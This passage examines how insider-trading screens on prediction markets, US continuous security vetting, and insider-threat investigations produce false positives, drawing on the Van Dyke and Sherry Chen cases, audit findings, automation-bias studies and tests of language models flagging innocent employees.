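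Other researchers narrow the list by testing each account's record. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026) summarises one such study, in which Gómez-Cram and colleagues applied a sign-randomisation test to Polymarket's complete history. This test randomly reverses the direction of a trader's bets many times to check whether the real choices earned more than the random ones. The study classed 3.14% of the 1.72 million accounts, about 54,000, as an "informed minority". It identified only 1,950 accounts, about one in 880, as candidates for trading on non-public information, so being well informed was not enough to make an account a suspect.

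In Yang's thesis on basketball betting, the anomaly detector learns only from behaviour before the game ends, so the result plays no part in raising an alert. But Yang had no confirmed insiders to test it on, and built a "pseudo-ground truth" from numerical criteria instead. The most unusual 1% of cases accounted for 11.7% of the profits. This suggests that unusual bettors win more, but talented gamblers would also win more.

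A search narrowed to military markets would miss someone who bet on an employer's secrets. The Collective's preferred remedy is to ban the kinds of market most vulnerable to insiders. A ban creates no false positives because it flags nobody, but it also ends honest betting on those events and takes away forecasts that some businesses find useful.

### The people charged so far

Criminal cases provide partial ground truth, although an accusation is not a conviction. The case furthest along is against Gannon Van Dyke, a US Army master sergeant. Prosecutors say that he helped plan and carry out the raid that removed Nicolás Maduro from power in Venezuela, spent $33,934 on 13 Polymarket trades beforehand, and made $409,881. He has pleaded not guilty, and his lawyers failed to get the case dismissed. Jury selection began in Manhattan on 7 December 2026, according to ABC News' *Jury selection starts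 in trial of soldier who placed Polymarket bets* (2026), which describes the trial as the first for insider trading involving a prediction market.

In May 2026, prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to bet on what people were searching for. He entered no plea at a court appearance that month, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026). His lawyers have since told a judge that they are considering several defences to the charge, which concerns more than $1.2 million, according to Law360's *Defense Gears Up To Fight Polymarket Insider Trading Case*. Israeli authorities indicted a civilian and a military reservist in February 2026 for allegedly using classified information to bet during the June 2025 war with Iran. In September, Tupikova's *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients* (2026) reported on an employee of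 the accounting firm. None of these reports mentions a conviction.

These five people are too few to measure a screen's sensitivity. Even if all five were guilty and the screen had flagged every one, a tester could conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 55% of such offenders. The cases are also unrepresentative, because prosecutors charge people they can identify. Mitts calls Van Dyke's case "the exception" because Van Dyke used a personal email address and was easy to trace.

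The cases show how the methods would order an investigator's work. Mitts and Ofir found a wallet whose winnings closely matched those in the Israeli case, but its most suspicious trade ranked only 3,662nd. An investigator who started at the top and spent one working day on each trade would have needed more than 14 years to reach it. If Van Dyke held all the contracts he allegedly bought until they paid out, he would have paid about 8 cents each, well within the Collective's price limit for long shots. But his average stake was $2,610, barely above the $2,500 minimum. A screen that applied that minimum to each trade would miss a bettor who staked slightly less.

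A verdict in Van Dyke's case may not settle whether a detector was right to flag him. The defence argued that the contracts are not swaps, which the charges require them to be, and intends to argue that people did not widely regard such bets by soldiers as improper. A jury could accept that he used secret information and still acquit him. Anyone who uses the verdict to test a detector has to decide whether the detector is meant to find people who bet on secrets or people who broke the law.

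Mitts and Ofir explain why betting on inside information is not always illegal. American securities law does not cover most of these contracts. The main anti-fraud rule of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and similar contracts, allows people to trade on information they obtained lawfully. Federal wire-fraud law requires the information to have had commercial value to whoever lost it, and the date of a raid may have had none. An alert about a relative who overheard a secret at dinner and bet on it could therefore be accurate about the facts even if the bet was not an offence.

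### What the platforms check

The CFTC supervises Kalshi, the largest US-based prediction market, which must monitor trading. Its head of enforcement, Robert DeNault, told ABC News that staff search social media, employment records and other public information for connections between a suspicious bettor and an event. The company also compares customers' names with federal lists of paid campaign staff, whom it bars from betting on elections. DeNault says these matches have prevented "hundreds of cases of insider trading". Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and passed that number in the first three months of 2026. According to Chepkova, it has since added employment checks that take place before customers trade in selected markets.

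Kalshi's approach has an advantage over any screen of the public ledger, because a job on a campaign is evidence from outside the trading record. It can also catch a bet before anyone knows the result. But none of Kalshi's figures is an error rate. The number of investigations does not show how many ended with an innocent explanation, and a match on a list does not prove that the customer is the person listed. Suppose a campaign worker shares a name with 5,000 other adults, and one adult in 50 has an account. About 100 customers would match the worker's name. An address or date of birth would clear most of them, so to estimate how many customers are wrongly blocked, an outsider would need to know whether Kalshi checks those details before or after it blocks a trade.

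Counting every blocked campaign worker as an insider also overstates how much insider betting the checks prevent. A junior employee who bets $20 on the candidate breaks Kalshi's simple, easily enforced rule but may know nothing that voters don't. The checks probably miss people close to insiders, such as a campaign manager's brother. Kalshi could measure both kinds of error by investigating a random sample of unflagged bets as thoroughly as the flagged ones and by publishing how many blocked customers later turned out to be eligible.

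Polymarket knows much less about its users. In March 2026 it banned bets based on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and bets by people who can influence the event. But its offshore exchange, which handles more than 90% of its volume, collected only an email address from each user, according to Business Insider. Polymarket has since increased its monitoring, and its surveillance led it to refer dozens of accounts to the US Justice Department for possible military insider trading, CNN reported in August. Tupikova (2026), in *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, calls the referrals evidence that the surveillance works. But the referrals are only suspicions until the accounts are shown to belong to insiders, and the Justice Department has not published the outcomes.

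*Kalshi CEO says prediction markets can catch insider trading* (Stephanie, 2026) reports chief executive Tarek Mansour's argument that transparent trading helps expose insiders. Transparency does produce leads, but when the Collective traced money on Polymarket, it found that the trail often ends at a company that holds funds for thousands of customers. Only an investigator with a subpoena can then learn the person's name. A platform that verifies identities can investigate a weak alert further than outsiders can investigate a strong one.

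### What an employer can do

Mitts thinks the most effective approach is to treat insider betting as an employee compliance matter, as companies already do with share trading. An employer knows who had access to a secret, so it can start with a short list of people. But the bettor may be a supplier or a friend, and the employer usually cannot tell which wallets belong to its staff.

Monitoring work computers for visits to betting sites is a poor way to detect insider betting. Prediction markets handled about $24 billion in trading in April 2026, so a visit is not unusual. Suppose that 800 of a company's 10,000 employees visit these sites and two of them are betting on its secrets. If every visitor triggered an alert, only 0.25% of the alerts would be correct.

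An employer could instead require staff to declare their prediction-market accounts and bar them from betting on its own business, as some firms do for share dealing. An insider is unlikely to declare the wallet they bet from, so the declarations would catch few people directly. But all staff would know the rule, and if an investigation later linked an undeclared wallet to an employee, the company could act on the breach without proving what the employee knew.

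## Judging alerts about people who hold security clearances

Americans who hold security clearances must tell their security office about arrests, foreign travel and money trouble, and failing to do so can count against them. Until recently, the government also reviewed them every five years for a top secret clearance and every ten for a secret one. Continuous vetting has replaced those reviews with automated searches of records.

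### From scheduled reviews to automated checks

In late 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets clearance policy, told more than 70 agencies to run credit and criminal-history checks on at least 5% of the staff with access to the most sensitive secrets, according to *Personnel Vetting* (2021), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). These checks were in addition to the usual reviews. From February 2020, agencies could enrol staff in automated vetting instead of carrying out a review, which helped to cut a backlog that had reached about 725,000 investigations.

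By October 2021 the Department of Defense had enrolled all its clearance holders, about 3.6 million people, in continuous vetting. In fiscal 2025 about 4.18 million federal employees and contractors were under continuous vetting, according to DCSA's *Personnel Vetting*. DCSA stopped offering the old reviews, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the group of senior officials who run the reform.

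Jones explains in *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* that contractors must still submit an updated questionnaire every five years, and that agencies can still order a full reinvestigation to resolve a serious alert.

The software searches seven kinds of record, some daily and others monthly: clearance eligibility, terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit and public records. Agencies may add their own data, including data from monitoring staff computers, so clearance holders may also be monitored by anomaly detectors like the one Oxford tried in three companies.

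When a search finds something, DCSA first assesses whether the alert is valid and worth investigating. A sound check would establish that the record belongs to this person, that it is current, and that the person has not already reported the problem. Investigators then gather the facts. Adjudicators, the officials who decide who may hold a clearance, may let the person keep access, help fix the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance. Some agencies use a separate system, run by ODNI, that sends each alert to the person's own agency for a decision.

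### Counting the alerts

ClearanceJobs Blog's *Update on DoD Continuous Evaluation Alert Statistics* gives the earliest detailed figures, which cover the programme up to June 2019. The blog's *8,000 Continuous Vetting Alerts Were Not Reported Beforehand by Clearance Holders* gives figures for contractors in fiscal 2021. For later years, the Performance Accountability Council publishes a bar chart without numbers, so Jones estimated the figures by measuring the bars.

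| Period | Alerts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2017 to June 2019 | 81,260, with 1.35 million people enrolled by the end | ClearanceJobs Blog |
| Part of fiscal 2021, contractors only | 19,000, on 14,000 people | ClearanceJobs Blog |
| Fiscal 2023 | About 30,000 a quarter | Jones |
| July to September 2025 | About 125,000 | Jones |
| October to December 2025 | About 50,000 | Jones |
| January to March 2026 | About 53,000 | Jones |

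The last four rows count what the Performance Accountability Council calls "actionable" alerts, which contain information the government did not already have. That information may be incorrect, and the alerts may not have led to any action. The council also reports about 1.13 such alerts per 100 enrolled people for October to December 2025, which fits Jones's estimate of 50,000.

The fall from 125,000 alerts to 50,000 in one quarter is too large to reflect a change in how clearance holders behave. The government probably changed its data sources, its filters or its method of counting. The Performance Accountability Council's *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY24 Q2* (2024) attributed an earlier rise to a large batch of files, fine-tuning of data sources and more reports from staff and their security managers. The number of alerts is therefore a poor measure of how many clearance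 holders are in trouble.

The rules required clearance holders to report issues themselves, but about 8,000 of the contractor issues had not come from them first. ClearanceJobs Blog gives this share as 48%, but 8,000 is 42% of the alerts and 57% of the people. The blog also says the 14,000 people were about 6% of cleared contractors, which implies only about 233,000 contractors. DCSA now has 948,000 enrolled, so the 6% may refer only to contractors enrolled at the time.

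The Department of Homeland Security counts alerts differently again. Jamison reports that the department handled more than 500,000 in one quarter of 2026, ten times the government-wide number of actionable alerts a few months earlier. It probably counts every match, including those that reviewers quickly discard. The department took 13 days on average to review an alert, and graded 92% as low risk, 6% as medium and 2%, or about 10,000 a quarter, as high. The grades indicate how serious an allegation would be if true, but the figures do not include how many were true.

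In September 2026 contractors were still asking DCSA for expected processing times. The council's reports do not give the share of alerts that prove invalid, the share that lead to a suspension or revocation, or the time DCSA takes to close an alert. For contractors, a rough ceiling on the share of alerts that led to a formal notice can be estimated from draft statements of reasons, which give notice that the Department of Defense intends to deny or revoke a clearance. The department issued just over 3,100 of these in the year to March 2021. If alerts had caused all of them, that would be about one for every six of the 19,000 alerts. The true share must be lower, because some notices will have gone to people applying for a clearance.

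### What the auditors found

GAO recommended in 2017 that ODNI develop measures of how well the automated checks work. ODNI agreed, and officials said they could evaluate the checks after collecting a year of data. In 2019 they said that they could not measure this accurately until the checks were fully implemented. By March 2021 they were waiting for data from every agency and had no date for the evaluation. ODNI had been collecting figures on the issues flagged, the actions that followed and the hours spent, but had not analysed them.

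GAO asked five agencies about their experience with the alerts. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) found that less than 1% of the alerts from one criminal-records check were relevant to its staff. By April 2021 it had closed only about a quarter of all the alerts it had received. ODNI officials estimated that a security officer can spend about 20 hours a month reviewing and following up alerts. If each alert took 15 minutes, the officer would get through 80 in that time, and at the CIA's rate fewer than one of them would concern staff of the officer's agency.

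The 1% comes from one agency and one kind of check, so it does not describe the whole programme. But it shows that a government system can run for years while nearly all alerts of one kind are irrelevant, and that nobody outside would know without an audit.

GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) compared 305 statistics that ODNI used to oversee seven agencies with the agencies' own case records for one quarter of 2024. The seven agencies cover more than 90% of clearance holders. Of the 305 statistics, 118 were inaccurate and 73 were incomplete, or 63% in all. More than half of the inaccurate ones were off by at least 50%. Only 14% of the statistics on continuous vetting were accurate and complete. The method could not detect errors in the case records themselves, so the statistics may be even less accurate.

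ODNI officials told GAO that they used the data to judge progress only on speed. GAO's priority recommendations still covered the reliability of the data in the summer of 2026, according to Executive Gov. If ODNI published a rate of invalid alerts now, readers would have good reason to ask how it had checked the figure.

The Performance Accountability Council lowered the grade for its own risk-management goal from "Fair" to "Poor" in early 2026, citing slow adoption. It kept the lower grade the next quarter because planned improvements were late. A programme can get a good grade on this scale by enrolling people quickly, even if its alerts are not useful.

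### From a true record to a real threat

Continuous vetting raises alerts about unpaid loans, but the government's greatest fear is that someone with access to secrets will sell them. How well the alerts defend against this depends on how often unpaid loans and the sale of secrets occur together.

The published alerts seldom touch on disloyalty. Of the 81,260 alerts up to June 2019, the Department of Defense sorted 55,642 by type.

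| Type of issue | Alerts | Share of those sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 30,858 | 55% |
| Criminal conduct | 14,426 | 26% |
| Alcohol | 5,149 | 9% |
| Drugs | 4,204 | 8% |
| Sexual behaviour | 813 | 1.5% |
| Allegiance to the United States | 183 | 0.3% |
| Personal conduct | 9 | Under 0.1% |

None fell under foreign influence or foreign preference, the two categories closest to recruitment by another country. The breakdown does not account for about 25,600 alerts, which may have been invalid, duplicates, or not yet sorted.

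Debt is a useful warning only if it is much more common among spies than among their loyal colleagues, so it is not enough for supporters to reply that spies often need money. If half of all spies were in financial trouble before they were caught, and 10% of their loyal colleagues were too, debt would have a likelihood ratio of 5. If 40% of loyal colleagues were, the ratio would be 1.25 and debt would be nearly worthless as a warning. To find the actual ratio, a study would need to compare the records of known spies with those of similar employees over the same years.

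If one clearance holder in 10,000 were a spy, alerts that were five times as likely to flag a spy as a loyal person would still flag about 2,000 loyal people for each spy they flagged. The more sensitive polygraph test has the same ratio and would produce about the same result at the FBI.

The government's rules treat crime, drinking, drugs and debt as reasons to doubt someone's reliability, so an accurate alert about a conviction is correct even if the person would never betray a secret. Screening for reliability is reasonable, but it is a mistake to count every bad debt as a success and then justify the monitoring by the harm a spy can do, because that mixes two definitions of success. The Department of Energy made a similar mistake when it counted confessions of pillow talk as successes for the polygraph.

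The same mistake can happen when judging people who failed to report a problem. ClearanceJobs Blog concluded from the 8,000 unreported issues that agencies should keep stressing the duty to report. But an unreported debt is weak evidence of concealment. An official quoted in Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting* said that people forgot to report events such as foreign travel, arrests and changes in marital status. A victim of identity theft may learn of a debt only from the alert.

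Some alerts need no such chain of inference. The fugitive warrant for attempted murder that the system found in July 2021 was a reason to remove the person's access whether or not they had any interest in espionage. An adjudicator could start by separating records that matter in themselves from those that matter only as a hint of something else. A record of the second kind, such as a debt, should lead only to a conversation about it unless other evidence turns up.

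### Wrong people, old charges and unequal effects

Many errors come from mistaken identity. A search by name and date of birth can return a stranger's conviction. The CIA's figure of under 1% suggests that this or something like it happened often, although GAO does not give the cause. Fingerprint matching is much safer. ClearanceJobs Blog's *Continuous Vetting Rap Back Program Update* reports that the FBI's Rap Back service, with more than 602,000 people enrolled through DCSA, produced 2,232 alerts in part of 2024, of which 1,258 were for arrests. The others included warrants, court updates and one alert about a dead person whose fingerprints were found at a crime scene.

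An arrest record can match the right person and still be misleading. Suppose police arrest an Air Force mechanic after a bar fight, and prosecutors drop the charge three weeks later because the mechanic was trying to stop the fight. If the court never sends the outcome to the database, the charge will look open for years. Rap Back's court updates help only when a court reports the result. DCSA should therefore look for the outcome of a charge before treating the arrest as an unresolved problem, and should not rely on the mechanic to find the paperwork.

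Accurate records can also count against some groups more than others. Police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans, and people on low pay fall behind on debts more often. If two groups each have 10,000 equally loyal employees, with alerts on 2% of the first group and 5% of the second in a year, and adjudicators suspend one flagged person in ten, they will suspend 20 people from the first group and 50 from the second. Every record may be correct and every adjudicator even-handed, so an audit that checked only the accuracy of the records would miss the difference. DCSA would have to compare alerts and outcomes by group to find it. The council's chart divides alerts only into new and previously reported.

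Publishing outcomes can also ease unnecessary fears. Winkie (2023), in *Mental health not costing many troops security clearances, data shows*, used official data to challenge the "pervasive myth" that troops often lose their clearances over psychological conditions. Someone who believes the myth may avoid treatment. If most people flagged over a debt keep their clearances, as seems likely, publishing the figure might persuade more people to report debts early.

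Slow handling adds to the harm even when the final decision is right. The number of alerts that needed a full investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics*. If investigators could close 9,000 a quarter, they would need nine months to close the 27,000. DCSA also has trouble reaching some of the people it flags, and an adjudicator should not mistake an outdated phone number for evasion.

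LaToya Coleman of the contractor ManTech has urged DCSA to involve employers' security officers in resolving alerts. These officers could often supply a current address, a payment plan or a court letter within a day. But the employer would then learn of an accusation that might concern somebody else. DCSA could avoid most of this problem by confirming that the alert matches the person before contacting the employer.

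### The case for continuous vetting

The main argument for the programme is that it finds problems sooner. DCSA estimates that it identifies problematic behaviour three years earlier than the old reviews did for high-risk positions, and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones. The three-year figure is plausible. Problems that arise at random between reviews would go undetected for half the interval on average, which is two and a half years on a five-year cycle and three years on the six-year cycle that backlogs had produced by 2017. The seven-year figure looks high, since half of a ten-year interval is five years. Late reviews might explain the gap, but the council doesn't say how the estimates were made.

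Timing matters most for serious events. In part of 2024, Rap Back found 1,258 arrests, only about one for every 480 people enrolled. Under the old schedule, some of these arrests would have stayed unknown for most of a decade unless somebody had reported them.

Supporters also argue that the change spares innocent people a great deal of intrusion, and the figures support this. Reviewing 4.18 million people once every ten years would mean 418,000 investigations a year, nearly all of people who had done nothing wrong. The automated checks produce 1.13 actionable alerts per 100 people each quarter, or about 189,000 a year, and reviewers can close many of those without opening an investigation. Scheduled reviews fell from 7,716 in the first three months of 2025 to 73 between April and June 2026. However, everyone is now monitored all the time, and the people still investigated are those who have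 been flagged, who may find an investigation more alarming than a routine review that all their colleagues also go through.

Ending the reviews also removed the best way to test the system. Full reinvestigations could uncover problems that the databases had missed, such as a hidden foreign contact, and so show how much the automated checks overlook. The government could recover most of this information by reinvestigating a random sample of enrolled people who have no alerts. If it examined 2,000 and found no serious problem, it could conclude with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.15% of such people, or as many as 6,300, had one.

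### Artificial intelligence, social media and low-risk jobs

DCSA has begun to use AI in background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who wants the technology to make "little tiny decisions" and then bring them to a human. This is a sensible division of work if the human can see how the AI reached each decision. If one check involves 20 such decisions, each is right 99% of the time, and errors are independent, about 18% of checks will contain at least one mistake, such as attributing a bankruptcy to the wrong person. A reviewer who receives only a finished summary is unlikely to spot it.

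An older tool called eVetting applies fixed rules that officials have approved. It adjudicates cases with no issues or only low-risk ones, and made more than 102,000 favourable decisions for 34 agencies in 2025. Because it approves people and leaves harder cases to human adjudicators, its direct mistakes are clearing people it should not have. A false match in a database can still harm an innocent applicant by sending the case to the slower human queue.

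Social media is not among the seven kinds of record that DCSA lists. In 2021 a DCSA official said that policy discussions about adding it were under way, according to the Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Posts would be harder to judge than court files because a program would have to decide whether an account belongs to the clearance holder, whether a remark is a joke, and whether a political opinion is relevant to security. Before adding social media, the government should run a pilot like Oxford's and publish how many accounts the software attributed to the wrong person.

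The larger change now in progress is the system's expansion to people without clearances. *PV Admin Transition Report* (2025) records that the entire national security workforce is enrolled, and agencies have since been adding people in positions of public trust who have no access to secrets. Just over half of that group had joined by June 2026. Low-risk staff are due to follow in 2027, with the whole vetted workforce enrolled by September 2028. Employees with no access to classified files cannot leak them, so an alert about a debt in this group is almost no evidence of espionage. Agencies that enrol such staff will have to justify each kind of check by the damage a person could do in that particular job.

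## Investigating an alert without assuming guilt

The systems in the earlier examples mostly flag innocent people, so an investigator needs a procedure that can clear someone as readily as it can build a case. The US Department of Commerce had no such procedure when it investigated Sherry Chen, a government hydrologist. Her case began when a manager at another agency became suspicious of her and reported her, not with a software alert.

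### The case against Sherry Chen

Xiafen Chen, a native of China who became a US citizen in 1997, modelled the Ohio River for the National Weather Service, part of the Department of Commerce. The fullest account of how the case began is *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce* (2018), a ruling by the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals.

In spring 2012 Chen visited her family in Beijing. At a nephew's request she met a former classmate, by then a vice minister of water resources, about a relative's contract dispute. He asked how American governments share the cost of repairing old dams and how much water the country holds. Chen didn't know, so back in Ohio she looked for answers, asked her supervisor, and telephoned Deborah Lee, a manager at the US Army Corps of Engineers, who directed her to a public web page. Everything Chen sent to Beijing was public.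 On 24 May, the day of the call, Lee emailed the Corps's security officer, describing Chen as "a US citizen, but a Chinese national" and worrying that a foreign interest was collecting the Corps's dam manuals. Lee later testified that she had meant a naturalised citizen.

Lee's worry deserved a check, which could have been quick. Chen had openly emailed her supervisor about the dams, and he had forwarded her query to Lee two weeks before the phone call. When agents eventually spoke to the supervisor, in June 2013, he said Chen had done what a good performer would do.

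The department's security agents searched Chen's work email, and more than a year after Lee's report two of them questioned her for about seven hours. They told her never to discuss the interview with anyone, even her superiors, according to a 2021 report by minority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee. If she had obeyed, she could not have asked for help from the people best placed to clear her.

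The case against Chen came to depend on a database of dams, part of which required a password. In October 2014 a grand jury indicted her on two counts of unauthorised access and two of lying to federal agents, and officers arrested her at work. But her office shared the password. A colleague, Ray Davis, kept it in a binder for emergencies, emailed it to Chen and logged in with her. The file she downloaded covered Ohio dams, which were part of her river model. Davis discussed all this with the agents, but they typed up only the interviews they considered material and left his out of the file.

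Prosecutors dropped the charges in March 2015, and the department began a disciplinary case. Its labour-relations specialist collected sworn statements about the shared password, but the two officials who proposed and ordered Chen's dismissal never saw those statements. One explained that she already had 519 pages. The department dismissed Chen in March 2016 on four charges. Two of them concerned river data that she had emailed to a former colleague for an academic paper, and had nothing to do with China.

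In April 2018 the judge upheld one of the four grounds for dismissal, because Chen had promised a colleague not to tell anyone about the data. The judge cut the dismissal to a 15-day suspension and wrote that the two officials seemed "more concerned about being right than doing the right thing". The judge also found that they had not discriminated against Chen. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, she maintains that the investigation and prosecution were discriminatory.

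The department challenged the ruling, and Chen remained on administrative leave. In 2021 the ACLU filed claims of false arrest and civil conspiracy on her behalf, according to Axios' *ACLU joins Chinese American scientist's lawsuit against U.S* (2021). The government settled in November 2022 for $550,000 and an annuity valued at $1.25 million over ten years, according to the Asian American Scholar Forum's *U.S. Government to Pay $1.8 Million in Damages* (2022). In *Xiafen Chen v. Department of Commerce* (2023), the Merit Systems Protection Board then dismissed the department's challenge as settled, more than ten years after Lee's email.

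### A security unit without oversight

The agents belonged to a small unit later called the Investigations and Threat Management Service. The Senate staff interviewed over 100 people, including more than two dozen whistleblowers, and concluded that the unit opened cases on employees without evidence in order to exaggerate its ability to find threats. The staff accepted that many of its other investigations concerned legitimate threats. One led to the conviction of an oceanographer for accepting a salary from the Chinese government. He served only one night in custody.

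The Department of Commerce's *Report of the Programmatic Review of the Investigations and Threat Management Service* (2021), written by the department's own lawyers, found that the unit had 11 investigators and about 1,945 open cases, of which 85% to 90% had probably seen no activity since before 2020. The lawyers could identify only two cases in the unit's history that had led to criminal charges. Hundreds of the open files concerned letters to the department that contained no apparent threat. According to Senate staff, one letter was a petition from schoolchildren to protect a species of whale, and the unit searched for the young author's name in an FBI database.

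An open case can harm an employee even if nobody is working on it. The Senate staff reported that open cases damaged employees' chances of promotion. The unit also investigated the staff of an entire office for four years. The department's lawyers thought this investigation was justified at first but could find no reason for its length. The department paid the sidelined employees about $1.18 million for a combined 127 months without duties. The unit referred three of them for prosecution, and prosecutors declined all three.

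In some of its later work, the unit used software to search the servers of several Commerce bureaus for Mandarin phrases, hoping to find staff whom Chinese talent-recruitment programmes had approached. The phrases included the word "thousand", which appears in the name of one programme but is so common that it would match innocent messages from almost anyone who writes in Mandarin. Whistleblowers also said that the unit ran ethnic surnames through databases. The department's lawyers found no evidence of this, and no firsthand or documentary evidence that bias had motivated any particular case, but the records were incomplete and some former agents declined interviews.

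The lawyers attributed the lack of oversight partly to employees' reluctance to question people who carried badges and claimed national-security powers. The unit also made its supervisors and lawyers sign non-disclosure agreements, and managers did not track how many allegations the unit confirmed. A unit that chooses its own suspects, keeps its own files and reports no outcomes can be wrong for years without anyone noticing. The department announced in September 2021 that it would close the unit.

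### Steps between an alert and an accusation

The procedure below would suit an employer's insider-threat team, and most of it would suit a bank. The Commerce lawyers recommended written rules for searches, regular reviews of open cases, separate roles and independent verification. Support for hiding names and for listing innocent explanations first comes more from reasoning than from trials in security offices.

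1. Write down the cause. The reviewer states what the system detected and which rule the activity might break, and closes the file if no rule fits. The file also records the reason for every later search, its scope, and who approved it. The Commerce unit sometimes requested employees' emails by phone or in person, so the lawyers could not count the searches.

2. Check the data and the identity. Somebody confirms that the account belongs to this person, that the times are in the right time zone, and that the record is current. This requires the name, so a colleague of the reviewer should do it.

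3. Hide the name until the reviewer finds cause. The reviewer sees the person's job and activity but not their birthplace, ethnicity or earlier alerts. In a small team the job may give the person away. Hiding the name also delays the most useful phone call, so the reviewer should be able to unmask the person the same day by giving a second colleague a written reason.

4. List the innocent explanations before collecting more evidence, and note which records would support each one.

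5. Look for evidence that the detector did not use, starting with the least intrusive. A calendar or a handover plan comes before a colleague, and a colleague before a search of private messages. Questions to colleagues should be neutral. "Who is moving the project archive?" gets the same answer as a question about theft, without starting a rumour.

6. Set a time limit, and close the file when it expires unless someone outside the team approves an extension. The Commerce unit opened at most 821 cases a year between 2015 and 2019. If it had closed each one within 60 days, it would have had about 135 open at a time.

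7. Separate the people who tune the detector from those who judge the cases. Someone who set the threshold has a reason to find that the alerts were right, and those verdicts may then train the next version.

For Maya Ortiz, the engineer who copied 400 files to a USB drive after resigning, the list in the fourth step might look like this:

| Explanation | What the reviewer would expect to find |
|---|---|
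| Handover to a successor | A request from the team leader, and files from Maya's own project |
| Routine backup | Similar copying in earlier months |
| Hijacked account | An unfamiliar computer, or door records placing Maya elsewhere |
| Theft | Files unrelated to her work, or attempts to hide the copying |

Writing the list first matters because the same fact can seem to fit whichever explanation the reviewer already has in mind. Copying everything in one evening sounds like theft, but an engineer with a week left in the job might do the same for a handover. Only the entries that differ between explanations help the reviewer choose.

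Having a second person decide a case does not protect the flagged person if the decision-maker sees only the evidence that others selected. One official proposed Chen's dismissal and another decided it, but neither saw the evidence that the investigators and lawyers had left out. The person who judges a case should receive a list of everyone interviewed, with the notes of each interview, and should be able to ask for anything missing. The investigator also has to question the flagged person at some point. One conversation may settle the matter, though the duty to notify them involves more than that conversation.

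### Does human review catch errors or ratify them?

Companies often respond to worries about false positives by promising that a human will review every alert, but this does little to prevent them if reviewers tend to agree with the machine. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. The strength of this bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is.

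*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

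At those rates, human review would be a weak second check. The imaginary employer's system flagged 8 thieves and 99 innocent people. Suppose its reviewers uphold 7 of the 8 correct alerts. If they rejected false alerts as often as the very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions, they would clear 45 of the innocent people, and 7 of the remaining 61 suspects, or 11%, would be thieves. If they did only as well as the inexperienced radiologists, 8% of the remaining suspects would be thieves, compared with 7.5% without any review.

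*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) describes a test of clinicians treating acute respiratory failure. They chose the right treatment 62% of the time alone and 50% of the time with an inaccurate AI. When the AI withheld some of its predictions, accuracy rose to 55%, but clinicians missed more of the patients who needed treatment. An employer that hides its weakest alerts from reviewers might see the same trade-off, with fewer false accusations and more missed thieves.

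Bad advice from a person can do similar damage. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* summarises another experiment, in which Gaube and colleagues gave doctors human-written advice and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made the doctors significantly less accurate whichever label it carried. Replacing the alert with a colleague's hunch, like Lee's email, would therefore not remove the problem.

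These experiments tested medical judgements and did not involve investigating a suspect. There is also evidence that the effect is smaller in real work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not detect it tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine that detected it also tested experts this way, but their evidence for the bias was much weaker. Many of the remaining studies paid online workers to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend.

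Officers at the European bank in ION's study dismissed nearly all of their insider-trading alerts. People who dismiss false alarms all day probably come to expect them, so they are more likely to dismiss a real case than to pursue a false one. A security team that receives one "high severity" alert a month, with a written account attached, is more like the radiologists and may accept the alert too readily.

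Asking reviewers to record their own opinion before they see the score may help. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people from the US Military Academy and the general public made an identification, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. The rate of switching to wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other. Those rates are far below the radiologists', but the tasks and measures were too different to attribute the gap to participants answering first.

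An employer can measure how often its own reviewers uphold false alerts by adding alerts with known innocent explanations to their queue. If the reviewers uphold 20 out of 50, their true rate is probably between 28% and 54%, and the employer should not describe human review as a safeguard. The reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which alerts are tests, and nobody should act against a real person because of a test alert.

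### Language models as investigators

An investigator can now give a language model thousands of an employee's messages and ask for a summary, as OpenAI has reportedly done with a version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. This saves weeks of reading, but the investigator may see a confidently written accusation, with quotations, before examining any of the evidence.

Flynt's simulated company, which had only three insiders, directly tests how often models accuse the wrong people. Among the models that tied on their final verdicts, DeepSeek v3.2 escalated three people for investigation and Llama 3.3 70B escalated 41, at least 38 of whom were innocent. Llama 3.3 had flagged 81% of the ordinary background activity it should have ignored, while DeepSeek had flagged 2%. Llama 4 Maverick flagged 6%, partly because it declined to cite some ambiguous evidence, and it missed genuine anomalies as a result.

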